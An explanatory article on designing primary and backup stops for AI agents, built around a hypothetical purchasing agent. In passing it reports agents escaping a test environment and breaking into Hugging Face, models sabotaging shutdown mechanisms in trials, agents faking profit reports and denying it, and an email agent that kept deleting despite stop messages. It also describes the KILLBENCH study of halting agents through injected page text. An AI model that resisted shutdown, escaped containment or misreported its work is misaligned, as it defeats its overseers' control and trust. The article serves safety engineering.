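# Stop buttons for AI systems: designing a primary stop and a backup that works when the primary fails

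## What a stop button for an AI system consists of

A stop button for an AI system is any means by which people can halt the system while it is running. The name comes from industrial machinery, where a red button cuts the drive of a saw or a press, and writers on AI use it interchangeably with "kill switch", "off switch" and "emergency stop". An ordinary shutdown closes a machine down in order and leaves it undamaged, while an emergency stop gives up some of that order for speed and has to be simple enough for a frightened person to use. Anyone near an escalator, for example, can see the danger and press the button, and the steps stop moving. An AI system that runs on computers in several places and acts through other companies' services has no single moving part to stop, so its button is only the visible part of a larger arrangement of people, programs and equipment.

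The idea reached the newspapers in June 2016, when Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University published a paper on "safely interruptible" agents, which do not learn to resist interruption. Its abstract described an operator who must now and then "press the big red button". The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) quoted that sentence, and The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over?* reported that scientists were developing a kill switch for AI. The danger was still in the future then, but ten years later companies give AI agents access to email, payments and production systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of the U.S. House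 introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). A Senate bill for an "emergency button" followed in September, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

### The parts of an agent

An AI agent carries out tasks over several steps with little human involvement, taking actions that a chatbot would only describe. Suppose a company uses one to buy its supplies. This purchasing agent reads requests from staff, compares suppliers, emails them, places orders and pays the invoices. It runs on a server that the company rents from a cloud operator. Its language model runs on another firm's machines, and that firm charges for each call.

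Processing an invoice shows how the parts work together. An email arrives with a bill for 4,200 dollars. The agent program, which is ordinary software on the rented server, adds the text of the bill to its standing instructions and sends both to the model. The model, a large neural network that turns text into more text, returns a few lines requesting a payment of 4,200 dollars to a named account. No money has moved yet. The program matches those lines to one of its tools, which are functions that let it act on outside services. It then contacts the company's bank using a stored credential, a password or digital key that gives access to the account. The bank makes the payment and returns a receipt, the program passes the receipt to the model, and the next round begins.

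*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems in operation, emphasises that a model can only emit a request, which the program that holds the account turns into an action. Because that program is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it, whatever text the model produces.

The program and the model depend on servers, processors and electricity. Perez lists who typically controls each place where a halt is possible, and for the purchasing agent the list is roughly as follows.

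| Part | In the purchasing agent | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that proposes each step | The model's provider |
| Agent program | The software that calls the model and carries out its outputs | The purchasing company |
| Tools and credentials | Email account, supplier websites, access to the bank | The purchasing company, with the bank and the email provider |
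| Servers | The rented server for the program; other servers for the model | The company or the cloud operator; the model's provider |
| Processors | The specialised chips on which the model runs | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | Electricity to the buildings that house the servers | Data centre or utility |

The company that owns the agent therefore controls perhaps half of it. A common objection to AI kill switches is based on this lack of full control. The Indian Express (2026) points out that there is no one plug to pull, since the machines are in many data centres around the world, with backup systems to keep them running through an outage. The objection is serious for anyone who wants to halt a widely used model everywhere at once. It has much less force for the purchasing company, which needs to halt one agent and can leave the model running for other customers. Jason Rebholz,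 head of the agent-security company Evoke Security, makes the same distinction in IT Brew. He compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally and advises IT teams to control their own agents.

### From the decision to the confirmation

A stop has five parts, and if any one of them fails, the stop fails. Someone or something decides that the system must halt. A signal carries that decision to a mechanism, which acts on the system. The system then has to reach a safe state, in which it does no further harm, and somebody has to confirm that it has halted. If each part worked 99% of the time and failed independently of the others, the stop would work only about 95% of the time.

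For the purchasing agent, the chain might start when a clerk notices three payments to a supplier nobody has heard of and clicks "stop" on a web page. The command travels over the network to the rented server, where a small program ends the agent program. Someone withdraws the payments that the bank has accepted but not yet made. The clerk then checks the bank's own list of transactions and sees that no new payments are appearing.

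Stops often fail because nobody triggers them, so a working mechanism is not enough. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. In July, after the transit authority had run a campaign reminding people of the buttons, the same escalator trapped another rider, and somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Trained professionals can also fail to act. Airlines require pilots to break off a landing when the approach is unstable, but pilots do so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

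The decision to stop an AI system can be automated. In a chemical plant's automatic shutdown system, sensors measure pressure or temperature, logic compares the reading with a threshold, and valves close when the reading crosses it. An agent that can pay an invoice in a second or two needs a similar mechanism, because a clerk who reads the payment confirmations each afternoon will always decide too late to stop those payments.

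A stop signal has to arrive, and it has to come from someone entitled to send it. On a railway, a passenger's alarm has to reach the driver, and the controllers have to hold the trains behind. Software signals also take time to spread, which is presumably why Microsoft, in its internal standard for responsible AI, asks developers to describe how long a switched-off feature takes to go off at every endpoint. The second requirement failed in a documented case that Perez cites. An impostor copied the display name of an agent's owner and ordered the agent to shut down, delete its files and give him administrator access, and by Perez's account it complied.

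The mechanism can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. The investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Plants are also the standard example of why stopping a system does not always make it safe. A running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power abruptly may release all of them at once, so operators shut the plant down in a fixed order. Stopping the purchasing agent at a bad moment may leave it having placed an order with one supplier without cancelling the order with another. Stopping it also does not undo emails already sent or payments already cleared.

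Confirmation gets the least attention of the five, though the AI Kill Switch Act is an exception. Under the Act, a company that receives a shutdown order would have to confirm to the Secretary of Homeland Security that it had carried the order out, and the department would then have to verify this by audit, telemetry (operating data that the system transmits), on-site inspection or other forensic review. Verification matters because a confirmation is only as reliable as its source. A web page that shows "stopped" as soon as it has sent the command confirms only that the command was sent. The agent's own report is even less reliable, so the clerk is right to check the bank's records. In one experiment that Perez summarises, AI agents doing financial work and facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the underlying data and denied it when questioned.

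Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. In about 80 per cent of these, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the part missing for harms through information or money was usually the decision, because nobody had clear authority to act. For physical harms and cases involving agents, it was usually the technical capacity to stop the system. These figures need some caution because language models did the coding and a database of harms tends to leave out systems that somebody stopped in time. Still, much of the remaining work for agents seems to be engineering.

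### Software and physical, primary and backup

Stops differ in how they are built and in when people use them, and discussions of kill switches often run the two together.

A stop is a software stop if a program runs between the press and the effect. A physical switch interrupts the power or the connection itself, with no program in between. Even a large red button on a desk is a software stop if it plugs into a computer and causes that computer to send a command. The cord that ties a motorboat's driver to the ignition works a physical switch. If the driver goes overboard, the cord pulls the switch and the engine stops. The plant that Triton attacked had a software stop, even though the stop worked by closing steel valves, because programmable controllers determined when the valves would close.

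Primary and backup refer only to the order of use. The primary stop is the one that operators should use first. The backup stop is a second one, for use when the primary has not halted the system. Neither word implies anything about construction, and all the combinations are possible:

- The purchasing company can end the agent program from a web page and, if that fails, have the bank block the agent's credential. Both stops are software.
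- If the company ran the agent program on a machine in its own office, the backup could be a breaker on the wall that cuts the machine's power, which would put a physical switch behind a software stop.
- In a warehouse with a robot the order may well be reversed. A worker first hits the button that cuts power to the motors, and if the contact has stuck, a supervisor sends a stop command from the control room.
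- Two breakers on the same supply line, one behind the other, make a physical primary and a physical backup.

A backup does not have to be physical, though many people expect it to be, probably because "pulling the plug" is the usual image of a last resort. The purchasing agent runs on machines in other firms' buildings, so the company may not be able to unplug them. A backup also does not have to be more drastic than the primary. Blocking one credential at the bank is narrower than ending the whole program, and it may be enough if the worry is payments.

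### Faults and resistance

Any of these stops can fail because part of the chain has a fault. The contact sticks, the program on the server hangs, the network loses the message, or the clerk is on holiday and nobody is watching. Safety engineers have dealt with faults for generations by estimating how often each part will fail, adding a second part where one is not enough, and testing them. Their methods assume that the machine will not act to prevent the stop, which hardly needed stating before AI. As Perez puts it, a train resists stopping only through its momentum and a chemical reaction only through thermodynamics. People have always obstructed regulators, but their machines have not done so on their own. At Volkswagen, for example, managers and engineers devised the scheme to program diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests.

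An AI agent may act against its own stop button, even without malice. Suppose the purchasing agent has instructions to finish the month's orders by Friday and learns from an email that the company will shut it down on Thursday. A shutdown would leave the orders unfinished, so a model that is good at finding ways to complete tasks may produce a command that copies the agent program to another server or edits the script behind the stop button. Researchers have seen models sabotage a shutdown mechanism in controlled trials, although the situations were artificial and, as Perez acknowledges, no one has figures for how often it happens in real use. Part of alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, is working out how to build agents without this tendency.

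The two kinds of failure can look identical to the clerk. The page says that the command was sent, but the payments continue. The network may have lost the message, or the agent may have changed the script that was supposed to receive it. The remedy depends heavily on the cause. Networks lose messages at a rate engineers can measure, and a second route will usually work when the first fails. Measured rates are little help against an agent that is searching for ways to keep working, because the search that disabled one route may also find a way to disable the other. The backup's reliability then depends on whether the agent's tools allow it to do so. Once the bank has blocked the credential, for example, payments will fail whatever text the model produces, unless the company has also given the agent the means to obtain a new credential.

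## Specifying what must stop and what state it must reach

Blocking the purchasing agent's bank credential stops its payments, but the agent program keeps running and can still email suppliers and place orders. Before building a stop, its designer has to write down which activities must cease and what state everything should be in afterwards. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but as Perez points out, it does not define a safe state or specify how a system reaches one.

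### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where a halt can take effect. The table orders them from the model down to the electricity, but this order is not a shutdown sequence.

| Place | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves running | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model produces no further output | Instructions already issued, which the program may still carry out | Model provider |
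| Tool interfaces | The program loses access to a service, such as the bank | The program, which may retry, switch to another tool or find another route | The company that runs the agent |
| Agent program's server | The program ends | The model, for everyone else who calls it; the program can also start again on another machine | That company or the cloud operator |
| Model's servers | The model stops answering requests | The program, with its earlier tool calls still under way | Model provider |
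| Processors | The model has no chips to run on | Chips already in place, because export controls cover buying them and not operating them | Chip maker or regulator |
| Power supply | The machines on that supply go dead | Effects in other systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

The purchasing company can withdraw its own access to the model, block the agent's tools and end the program, but any one of these alone may not stop the agent's activity. If the company only withdraws access to the model, the program may still send the bank a payment that the model requested a moment earlier. If it only blocks the bank credential, the program passes the bank's refusal to the model, which may then propose an email asking the supplier to charge the company's card. If it only ends the program, a cloud service that automatically restarts crashed programs may start it again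 within a minute.

A specification for this agent would name at least three halts: block the bank credential, block outgoing email, and end the program with automatic restart turned off. The bank credential comes first because payments are the hardest to reverse. The company also needs the agent's logs to find out what it did, so the program should copy them to another machine continuously while it runs. Perez found no law that sets such an order. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act lists four measures (stopping the model's output, ending access, suspending a pattern of use and shutting the system down) and would make developers preserve the model and its telemetry, but it does not specify which comes first.

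The designer also determines which uses of the system anyone can later stop without stopping the rest. In June 2026 the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring access until 1 July. The purchasing company would have a small version of this problem if the agent used one login for the bank, the email account and the order system, because the company could then stop the payments only by stopping everything.

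There may be more than six places to intervene. In the break-in at Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify. Perez counts that channel as another place. Closing it would have left every agent running, though presumably less able to coordinate.

### Three categories of stop

Machine builders classify stops by whether and when they cut the power. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes for users of the company's robot arms. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

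In a category 0 stop, the motors have no power, so only friction and mechanical brakes slow the machine, wherever it is in its movement. In a category 1 stop, the motors themselves slow it. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors stop the robot and the controller removes their power after about one second.

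The standard covers machinery, but each category has a reasonable counterpart in a software agent. For category 0, somebody ends the agent program instantly, even in the middle of a task, and revokes its credentials. For category 1, the program accepts no new steps, finishes or cancels the current one, saves a list of everything outstanding and ends, and then somebody revokes its credentials. This needs a time limit like the robot's one second, because a program that hangs during these steps would otherwise keep running with valid credentials. Category 2 corresponds to a pause, in which the program stays in memory with its credentials valid and can resume where it left off.

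Sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode and rules it out when there is danger. The same rule seems right for AI agents, because an agent paused under category 2 still has everything it needs to act, and one mistaken "resume" will restart it. A clerk who wants to check an odd invoice can pause the agent, but if it has made three payments to a supplier nobody has heard of, it needs a category 0 or 1 stop.

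The standard does not specify which of those two to use. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* leaves the choice to the risk assessment, an analysis of what could go wrong with the particular machine. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*, which covers the equivalent American standard, adds that a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state. The purchasing agent would therefore have to restart from the company's records, because the unfinished exchange with the model may contain whatever made it go wrong.

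### When an abrupt stop does harm

An escalator may have two kinds of stop. In an ordinary stop, Washington's escalators slowed to a halt over a distance of up to 60 inches, according to Perez, because a sudden halt can throw riders off balance. The emergency button stopped them at once, despite that risk.

The risk is much greater in a chemical plant. Pumps might feed two liquids into a tank, where they react and give off heat, while another pump circulates cooling water. Cutting the power to the whole installation stops all the pumps, but the liquids already in the tank keep reacting. Without cooling, the rising temperature speeds up the reaction, and the pressure climbs until a relief valve opens or the tank bursts. Operators avoid this by closing the feed first, keeping the cooling on until the reaction has died down, lowering the pressure and only then switching off. Perez notes that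 even a US federal court that halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger must let it stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

Engineers commonly design a plant's automatic shutdown so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards its safe state. This works because they decide beforehand which position each valve will take when its power fails. For instance, the feed valve springs shut and the cooling valve springs open. Cutting power immediately is safe only if somebody has worked out what every part will do without it.

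If someone ends the purchasing agent's program just after it has sent the bank a payment of 4,200 dollars but before it has recorded the receipt, the payment still goes through. The company's books still list the bill as unpaid, so the agent pays it again after the restart. A category 1 stop would have waited the extra second for the program to record the receipt.

An orderly stop depends on whatever carries it out, though. A robot can't brake with its motors if the motors have failed. If the purchasing agent's model decides which orders to cancel during the shutdown, the company is giving more time and access to a model that somebody has just judged unsafe. Fixed program steps, such as waiting for a receipt and saving a list, should complete the shutdown instead. If the company also suspects the program, it should cut the program off at once and correct any double payments later.

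### The Cruise crash

A stop can also bring a system to the wrong state. On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and came to a halt 1.8 seconds after the impact. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

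The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these events for the investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published. It identified no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car's response to a collision depended on where it had been hit. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, and to respond more mildly to a side collision by stopping in the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her at the side. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so it drove on to reach the lane.

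Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. The woman's body resisted the wheels, and one began turning out of step with the others. The car registered this as a malfunction and slowed to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used the same published records in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) to criticise the state the car was trying to reach. The industry calls this state a "minimal risk condition", but the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and another state may well be safer. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from the remote staff before it moved again, since it had recently been tracking a pedestrian who had probably been struck. Although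 Exponent was working for Cruise, it similarly concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Pulling over is a reasonable rule, because a car that stays where it stops can block traffic and emergency crews, as Cruise's cars had already done in San Francisco. Staying put and pulling over are each safe in some situations, but the designers made the choice between them depend on the car's perception just when a collision had made that perception unreliable. Waiting for permission to move would have blocked a lane for a few minutes.

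The purchasing company could make a similar mistake by deciding that the safe state is one with no open orders, and having the agent program cancel them all whenever somebody presses stop. If the only problem was one supplier's bank details, the company would lose a month's supplies unnecessarily. Freezing everything usually does less harm, because it only leaves some bills unpaid for a day while a person checks each open order.

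However, freezing is not safe for every agent. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy allocation and diverts power away from the desalination plants that supply most of its drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and restoring their capacity takes days. The safe state in this case must include a working water supply, so something else must be ready to take over the agent's job.

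### What continues after a halt

Freezing the agent program does not freeze what it has already set going in other systems. At the purchasing company, several things may outlast it:

- Queued payments stay with the bank, which will make them tomorrow morning whether or not the program still exists. Somebody with authority over the account has to cancel them before then.
- Scheduled jobs can bring the agent back. If it has set a timer on the server to check prices at six each morning, that timer is separate from the program and may start it again.
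- Child agents, which the agent started to handle part of its work, are programs of their own and may run on other servers. Ending the parent does not necessarily end them, and the company can only end the ones it knows about, so it needs a record of each from the moment it starts.
- Messages already sent will go on having effects. A supplier who has received an order may ship the goods, and a person has to write to withdraw it.

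An opinion piece in Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. It advises checking unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting the agent. It also reports August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. Cutting those links would help with child agents that nobody has listed, because they would get no new steps from the model, but it would not affect a payment the bank has already received.

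The company can describe its safe state as conditions a clerk can check without asking the agent. The bank shows no pending payments from the agent's account, the email provider shows nothing sent since the stop, the cloud operator shows no running copies or timers, and a named person has the list of open orders.

### A time budget

How much there is to clean up depends largely on how long the stop takes. Suppose the clerk needs 30 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 60 seconds to decide what to do, and the halt needs another 10 seconds to take effect. An agent that performs two actions a second will get through 200 of them in the meantime:

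(30 + 60 + 10) seconds × 2 actions per second = 200 actions

If every action were a payment of 4,200 dollars, 840,000 dollars would leave the account. Most of the agent's actions are reading and comparing, but a faulty agent may not keep to its usual mix, so the plan should assume the worst case.

Eliminating the minute of deciding would prevent 120 actions, while a mechanism that takes effect in 1 second instead of 10 would prevent only 18. One way to shorten that minute is to settle the decision in advance. According to Gulf News, OpenAI has a rule that after one of its most severe monitoring alerts, staff should pause the relevant activity unless they establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Staff therefore don't have to prove that the danger is real before pausing, but at two actions a second, a system could still take 3,600 actions in those 30 minutes.

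Automatic triggers are much faster. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged about 95 per cent of an agent's violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At two steps a second, that is less than two seconds' warning, which is enough time for a program to act but not for the clerk.

The company can also limit what the agent can do before the stop takes effect. A rate limit caps how often the agent may do something, for example one payment a minute. With a delay on irreversible actions, the bank holds each payment for, say, ten minutes, during which the company can cancel it. The table shows how many payments are permanently lost in the worst case. The first column of figures is for the 100-second stop, and the second is for a clerk who takes half an hour to notice. In both cases, the stop is assumed to cancel any payments still on hold.

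| Arrangement | Stopped after 100 seconds | Stopped after 1,870 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 200 | 3,740 |
| One payment a minute | 2 | 32 |
| Ten-minute hold | 0 | 2,540 |
| Both | 0 | 22 |

The hold prevents all losses if somebody stops the agent within ten minutes, but after that losses mount as fast as they would without it. The rate limit always lets a few payments through, but it keeps the losses bearable even when nobody is watching. It also needs a cap on the size of each payment, or the agent could send the 840,000 dollars in a single payment. The bank, or a program that the agent cannot change, has to enforce the hold and the limits.

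Limits like these also slow down legitimate work. At one payment a minute, 300 invoices at the end of the month take five hours, which the company can probably tolerate. Delays are a bigger problem for an agent that trades shares. Perez describes an agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and unwinding completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. A ten-minute hold would have prevented the loss, but it would also make the agent useless for most trading, so its owner has to rely on small trading limits and an automatic trigger.

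## Building the primary stop in software

The primary stop for an AI agent is usually software, mainly because staff can operate it remotely. If the purchasing agent starts making odd payments on a Sunday, a clerk at home can block its bank credential and email and end its program, even if the rented server is in another country.

Software can also halt one agent among many. If the company runs ten agents on the same server, cutting the server's power stops all ten, while a command can stop just one if the bank and the server can tell the agents apart. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to give each agent its own identity. Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that staff can then see which agent did something odd and switch off only that one. A software stop can also give the program a few seconds to save its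 list of open orders and finish its log, which a power cut does not.

The mechanisms below run from the mildest to the most severe. The mildest depends entirely on the model's cooperation.

### Telling the model to stop

The clerk types "stop" into the chat window that staff use to request supplies. The agent program adds the word to the text it sends to the model. If this works, the model returns no further requests for action. This is a good way to correct an agent that has misunderstood a task, because it preserves the work so far and lets the clerk explain what to do instead.

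A message telling the model to stop has no effect until the program next calls the model. If the model has just requested forty actions in one reply, the program may well carry out all forty first, which takes 20 seconds at two actions a second. The model may also keep requesting actions after it receives the message. The failure is easy to miss because a model can return "I have stopped" while the program still has actions in its queue.

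Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a failure in posts on X in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model work through a person's own accounts. She had told it to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit, and by her account her instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to the computer hosting it and stopped it there.

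This is one user's account of one incident, but it illustrates a weakness in the design. Both the rule against deleting and the order to stop existed only as text for the model to read. The program itself could have recognised the word "stop" in Yue's message and halted without calling the model.

### How often text halts an agent

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) measured how often text alone halts an agent. In its benchmark, KILLBENCH, a website's owner wants to halt someone else's agent, such as one collecting the names and phone numbers of everyone listed on the site. The owner has no access to the agent's program or model and can only put text on the pages it reads.

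The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 prompts for eight kinds of harmful tasks, from harassment to scanning a site for security holes. They disguised the requests with ten known methods of getting past a model's refusals. They then placed a stop text in the second page each agent opened. The agents ran on four models (GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6) and on a version of Qwen without its safety training.

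Some agents refused the task before they reached the text, so the main measure leaves them out:

halt rate = agents that halted on first reading the text ÷ agents that had not already refused

If 20 agents out of 100 refuse at the start and 40 of the other 80 halt when they read the text, the halt rate is 50 per cent. An agent that stops later, after doing part of the harmful task, does not count as halted.

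Lee and his co-authors compared four texts: a manually written command to halt, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised on a small model to trigger a refusal, and AutoGuard, which came from an automated search for wording that leads models to conclude that their task is illegitimate. They also tested the texts on agents doing harmless tasks, but only with GPT-5.2.

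| Text in the page | Average halt rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks still completed (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The averages cover a wide range. AutoGuard halted 98 per cent of the agents that ran on Grok-4.3 and could read images, but across all four texts the rate was 46 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 9 per cent for Gemma4. When an agent's own instructions were to ignore stop signals in web pages, AutoGuard's average rate fell to 16 per cent. The last column is just as discouraging, because the texts that halted harmful agents also halted most of the harmless ones.

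These rates are upper limits, because the experiment made sure every agent saw the text. If real agents skipped the page or cut the text half the time, AutoGuard's 47 per cent would fall to about 24. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as the one between AutoGuard and the handwritten command, mean little.

A stop made of text therefore works only if the text reaches the model, the model obeys it, and the agent's operator hasn't told the agent to do otherwise. It also relies on the same weakness as prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in a web page or email. Developers are trying to remove that weakness, and an agent that ignores commands in strangers' web pages will probably ignore a stop command there too. The purchasing company should welcome this, because a fraudulent supplier could otherwise command its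 agent, and the company has better ways to stop the agent. But the owner of a website the agent visits may have few other ways to stop it.

KILLBENCH does not measure how well a clerk's own messages work. The model receives them as instructions from its user, so they presumably carry more weight than text in a web page, but Yue's messages had that advantage too.

### Keeping the control out of the agent's reach

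The obvious remedy is a stop that works whatever the model returns. This is the core of the interruptibility principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, including Yue. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, by means the agent cannot tamper with. This definition covers the whole arrangement around the agent, whereas alignment theorists use "interruptible" more narrowly, for an agent that learns neither to prevent nor to seek its own interruption.

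It advises developers to build the stop outside the agent's "reasoning loop", in which the program repeatedly calls the model and acts on its reply. Stops inside the loop include a tool that the model has to call and a written instruction telling the model to halt when asked.

A stop that runs outside the agent's loop can still fail if the agent has permission to change it. Suppose the script behind the clerk's stop button is on the rented server, in a folder that the agent program can change. The disk fills up, the model proposes deleting old files to make room, and the agent program deletes the script along with them. Nobody finds out until the clerk clicks "stop". The agent has disabled the stop without trying to resist it. The company can prevent this by keeping the script and its settings under a separate account with the cloud operator and never giving the agent that account's password.

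Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority reached the same conclusion in a case study of OpenClaw. Bengio and colleagues report that the authority recommended running kill switches on a separate control plane, meaning the systems that start, configure and stop an agent rather than those it works in. Similarly, Huawei's HarmonyOS operating system for phones forbids agents to disable the "back" key or the functions that end a program.

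The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August 2026, which formal guidance is due to replace, approaches the problem from a computer security perspective. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency warns organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because people can bypass them. It recommends running the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model in separate places where possible. It also warns that agents can find weaknesses in the controls around them. Heaton notes that a single layer of containment is therefore not enough when the stakes are high.

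Both documents base their advice on research and current practice, but neither gives failure rates for the stops it recommends. The Consensus also leaves out agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goals, so its guidance may not cover the harder case of a model that actively resists shutdown.

### A flag that the program checks

The mildest stop that meets these conditions is a flag, a stored value that says either "run" or "stop". The agent program reads it before every action, and only the company's staff can change it:

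```
repeat:
    actions = ask_model(history)
    for each action in actions:
        if read_flag("purchasing-agent") == "stop":
            save_open_work(actions, history)
            end program
        result = perform(action)
        record(action, result)
        add result to history
```

The program checks the flag immediately before `perform`, so at most one action, the one already under way, can go through after the clerk presses stop. A model may take 20 seconds to reply, and a single reply may contain several actions. If the program checked the flag only at the top of the loop, before calling the model, it could carry out a whole batch of payments after the clerk had pressed stop.

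Reading a flag from a nearby database takes a few milliseconds, so at two actions a second the stop normally takes effect within about half a second. If the program saves those milliseconds by remembering the flag for a minute between readings, the agent could take 120 more actions after someone presses the button. The check also needs a rule for when it cannot read the flag, a choice that matters most when designing the backup.

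A flag fails if the program never reaches the check. The program may hang during a long download, or a developer may add a new tool and forget to put the check in front of it. A child agent may run older code that lacks the check. In each case the flag is set but outside services continue to record activity, so staff should compare the time the button was pressed with the time of the last action at the bank and the email provider.

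A gateway removes some of these gaps. It is a small separate program that holds the credentials and passes on every request from the agent to the bank, the email provider and the suppliers. Because the gateway checks the flag, a new tool or a faulty agent program cannot skip the check unless there is another route to those services. The gateway can also slow the agent down without stopping it, for example by allowing one payment every ten minutes while a clerk looks into an odd invoice.

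The record of actions helps people clean up after a stop. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud has proposed "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that people can reverse each group as a unit. The purchasing company could group an order with its payment and cancel both together.

### Ending the program and everything it started

If the program does not respond to the flag, the operating system can end it. Linux, which runs most rented servers, has two signals for this. The first tells the program to exit and gives it a chance to clean up, and the second ends it immediately. By default, Docker, a widely used tool for running programs in isolated packages called containers, sends the first signal, waits ten seconds and then sends the second. This is close to a category 1 stop on a machine, including the time limit.

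The stop must also reach any child programs, such as a script that the agent launched to compare prices. If the agent and all its children run in one container on a single server, stopping the container ends them all. Children on other servers need their own stop commands. Tencent Cloud goes further and gives each agent session its own virtual machine, which it shuts down and clears when the session ends, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Clearing the machine also destroys evidence, so the logs must be saved elsewhere first.

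The most common mistake is to overlook automatic restart. Cloud services often have a supervisor, a program that keeps a set number of copies of another program running. If the clerk ends the agent while the supervisor is still set to run one copy, the supervisor will start a new one within seconds. The stop must set that number to zero first and delete any timers that could start the agent again. If the agent has restarted, the cloud operator's list of running programs will show a copy with a start time later than the stop.

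The command can fail in two other ways. The server may be unreachable, so the command gets no answer and the clerk cannot tell whether the agent is still running. Occasionally a program is stuck waiting for a disk, and even the second signal takes effect only when the wait is over.

### Taking away credentials, network access and the model

The remaining mechanisms take away what the program needs instead of stopping it directly. They are useful when nobody can reach the server, or when nobody is sure that every copy has ended.

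The company can revoke the agent's credentials. If the bank checks its own records at every request, the next payment fails within seconds. But some services issue a token, a signed digital pass with an expiry time, and accept it until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. At one payment a minute, an agent with an hour left on its token could make 60 more payments, compared with five if tokens lasted five minutes. This is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to use short-lived credentials.

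Revoking credentials also fails if the company forgets one. For the NCSC, credentials include API keys (passwords for programs), permissions granted to other applications, keys for logging in to servers, and sessions that are already logged in. Open sessions are easy to overlook because changing a password does not always end them. A forgotten credential shows up in the bank's log as payments made under a key or session that nobody had listed.

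Closing the agent's network access blocks every outside service at once. Heaton summarises the NCSC's four levels of access, and the level affects how much this stop achieves:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only a list of approved destinations.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs in the same closed environment.

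The purchasing agent belongs on level 2, with the bank, the email provider, the suppliers and the model's provider on its list. Staff can stop its outside activity by emptying the list. At level 4, closing the network would not stop an agent that works on local files with a local model, so staff would have to end the program.

New network rules usually take effect within seconds, but many firewalls apply them only to new connections, so staff also have to drop existing connections. They should leave one route open for the logs and another for their own commands, or they will lock themselves out. If the firewall shows no traffic but new orders from the agent keep appearing, the agent has a route that bypasses the firewall or a copy is running elsewhere.

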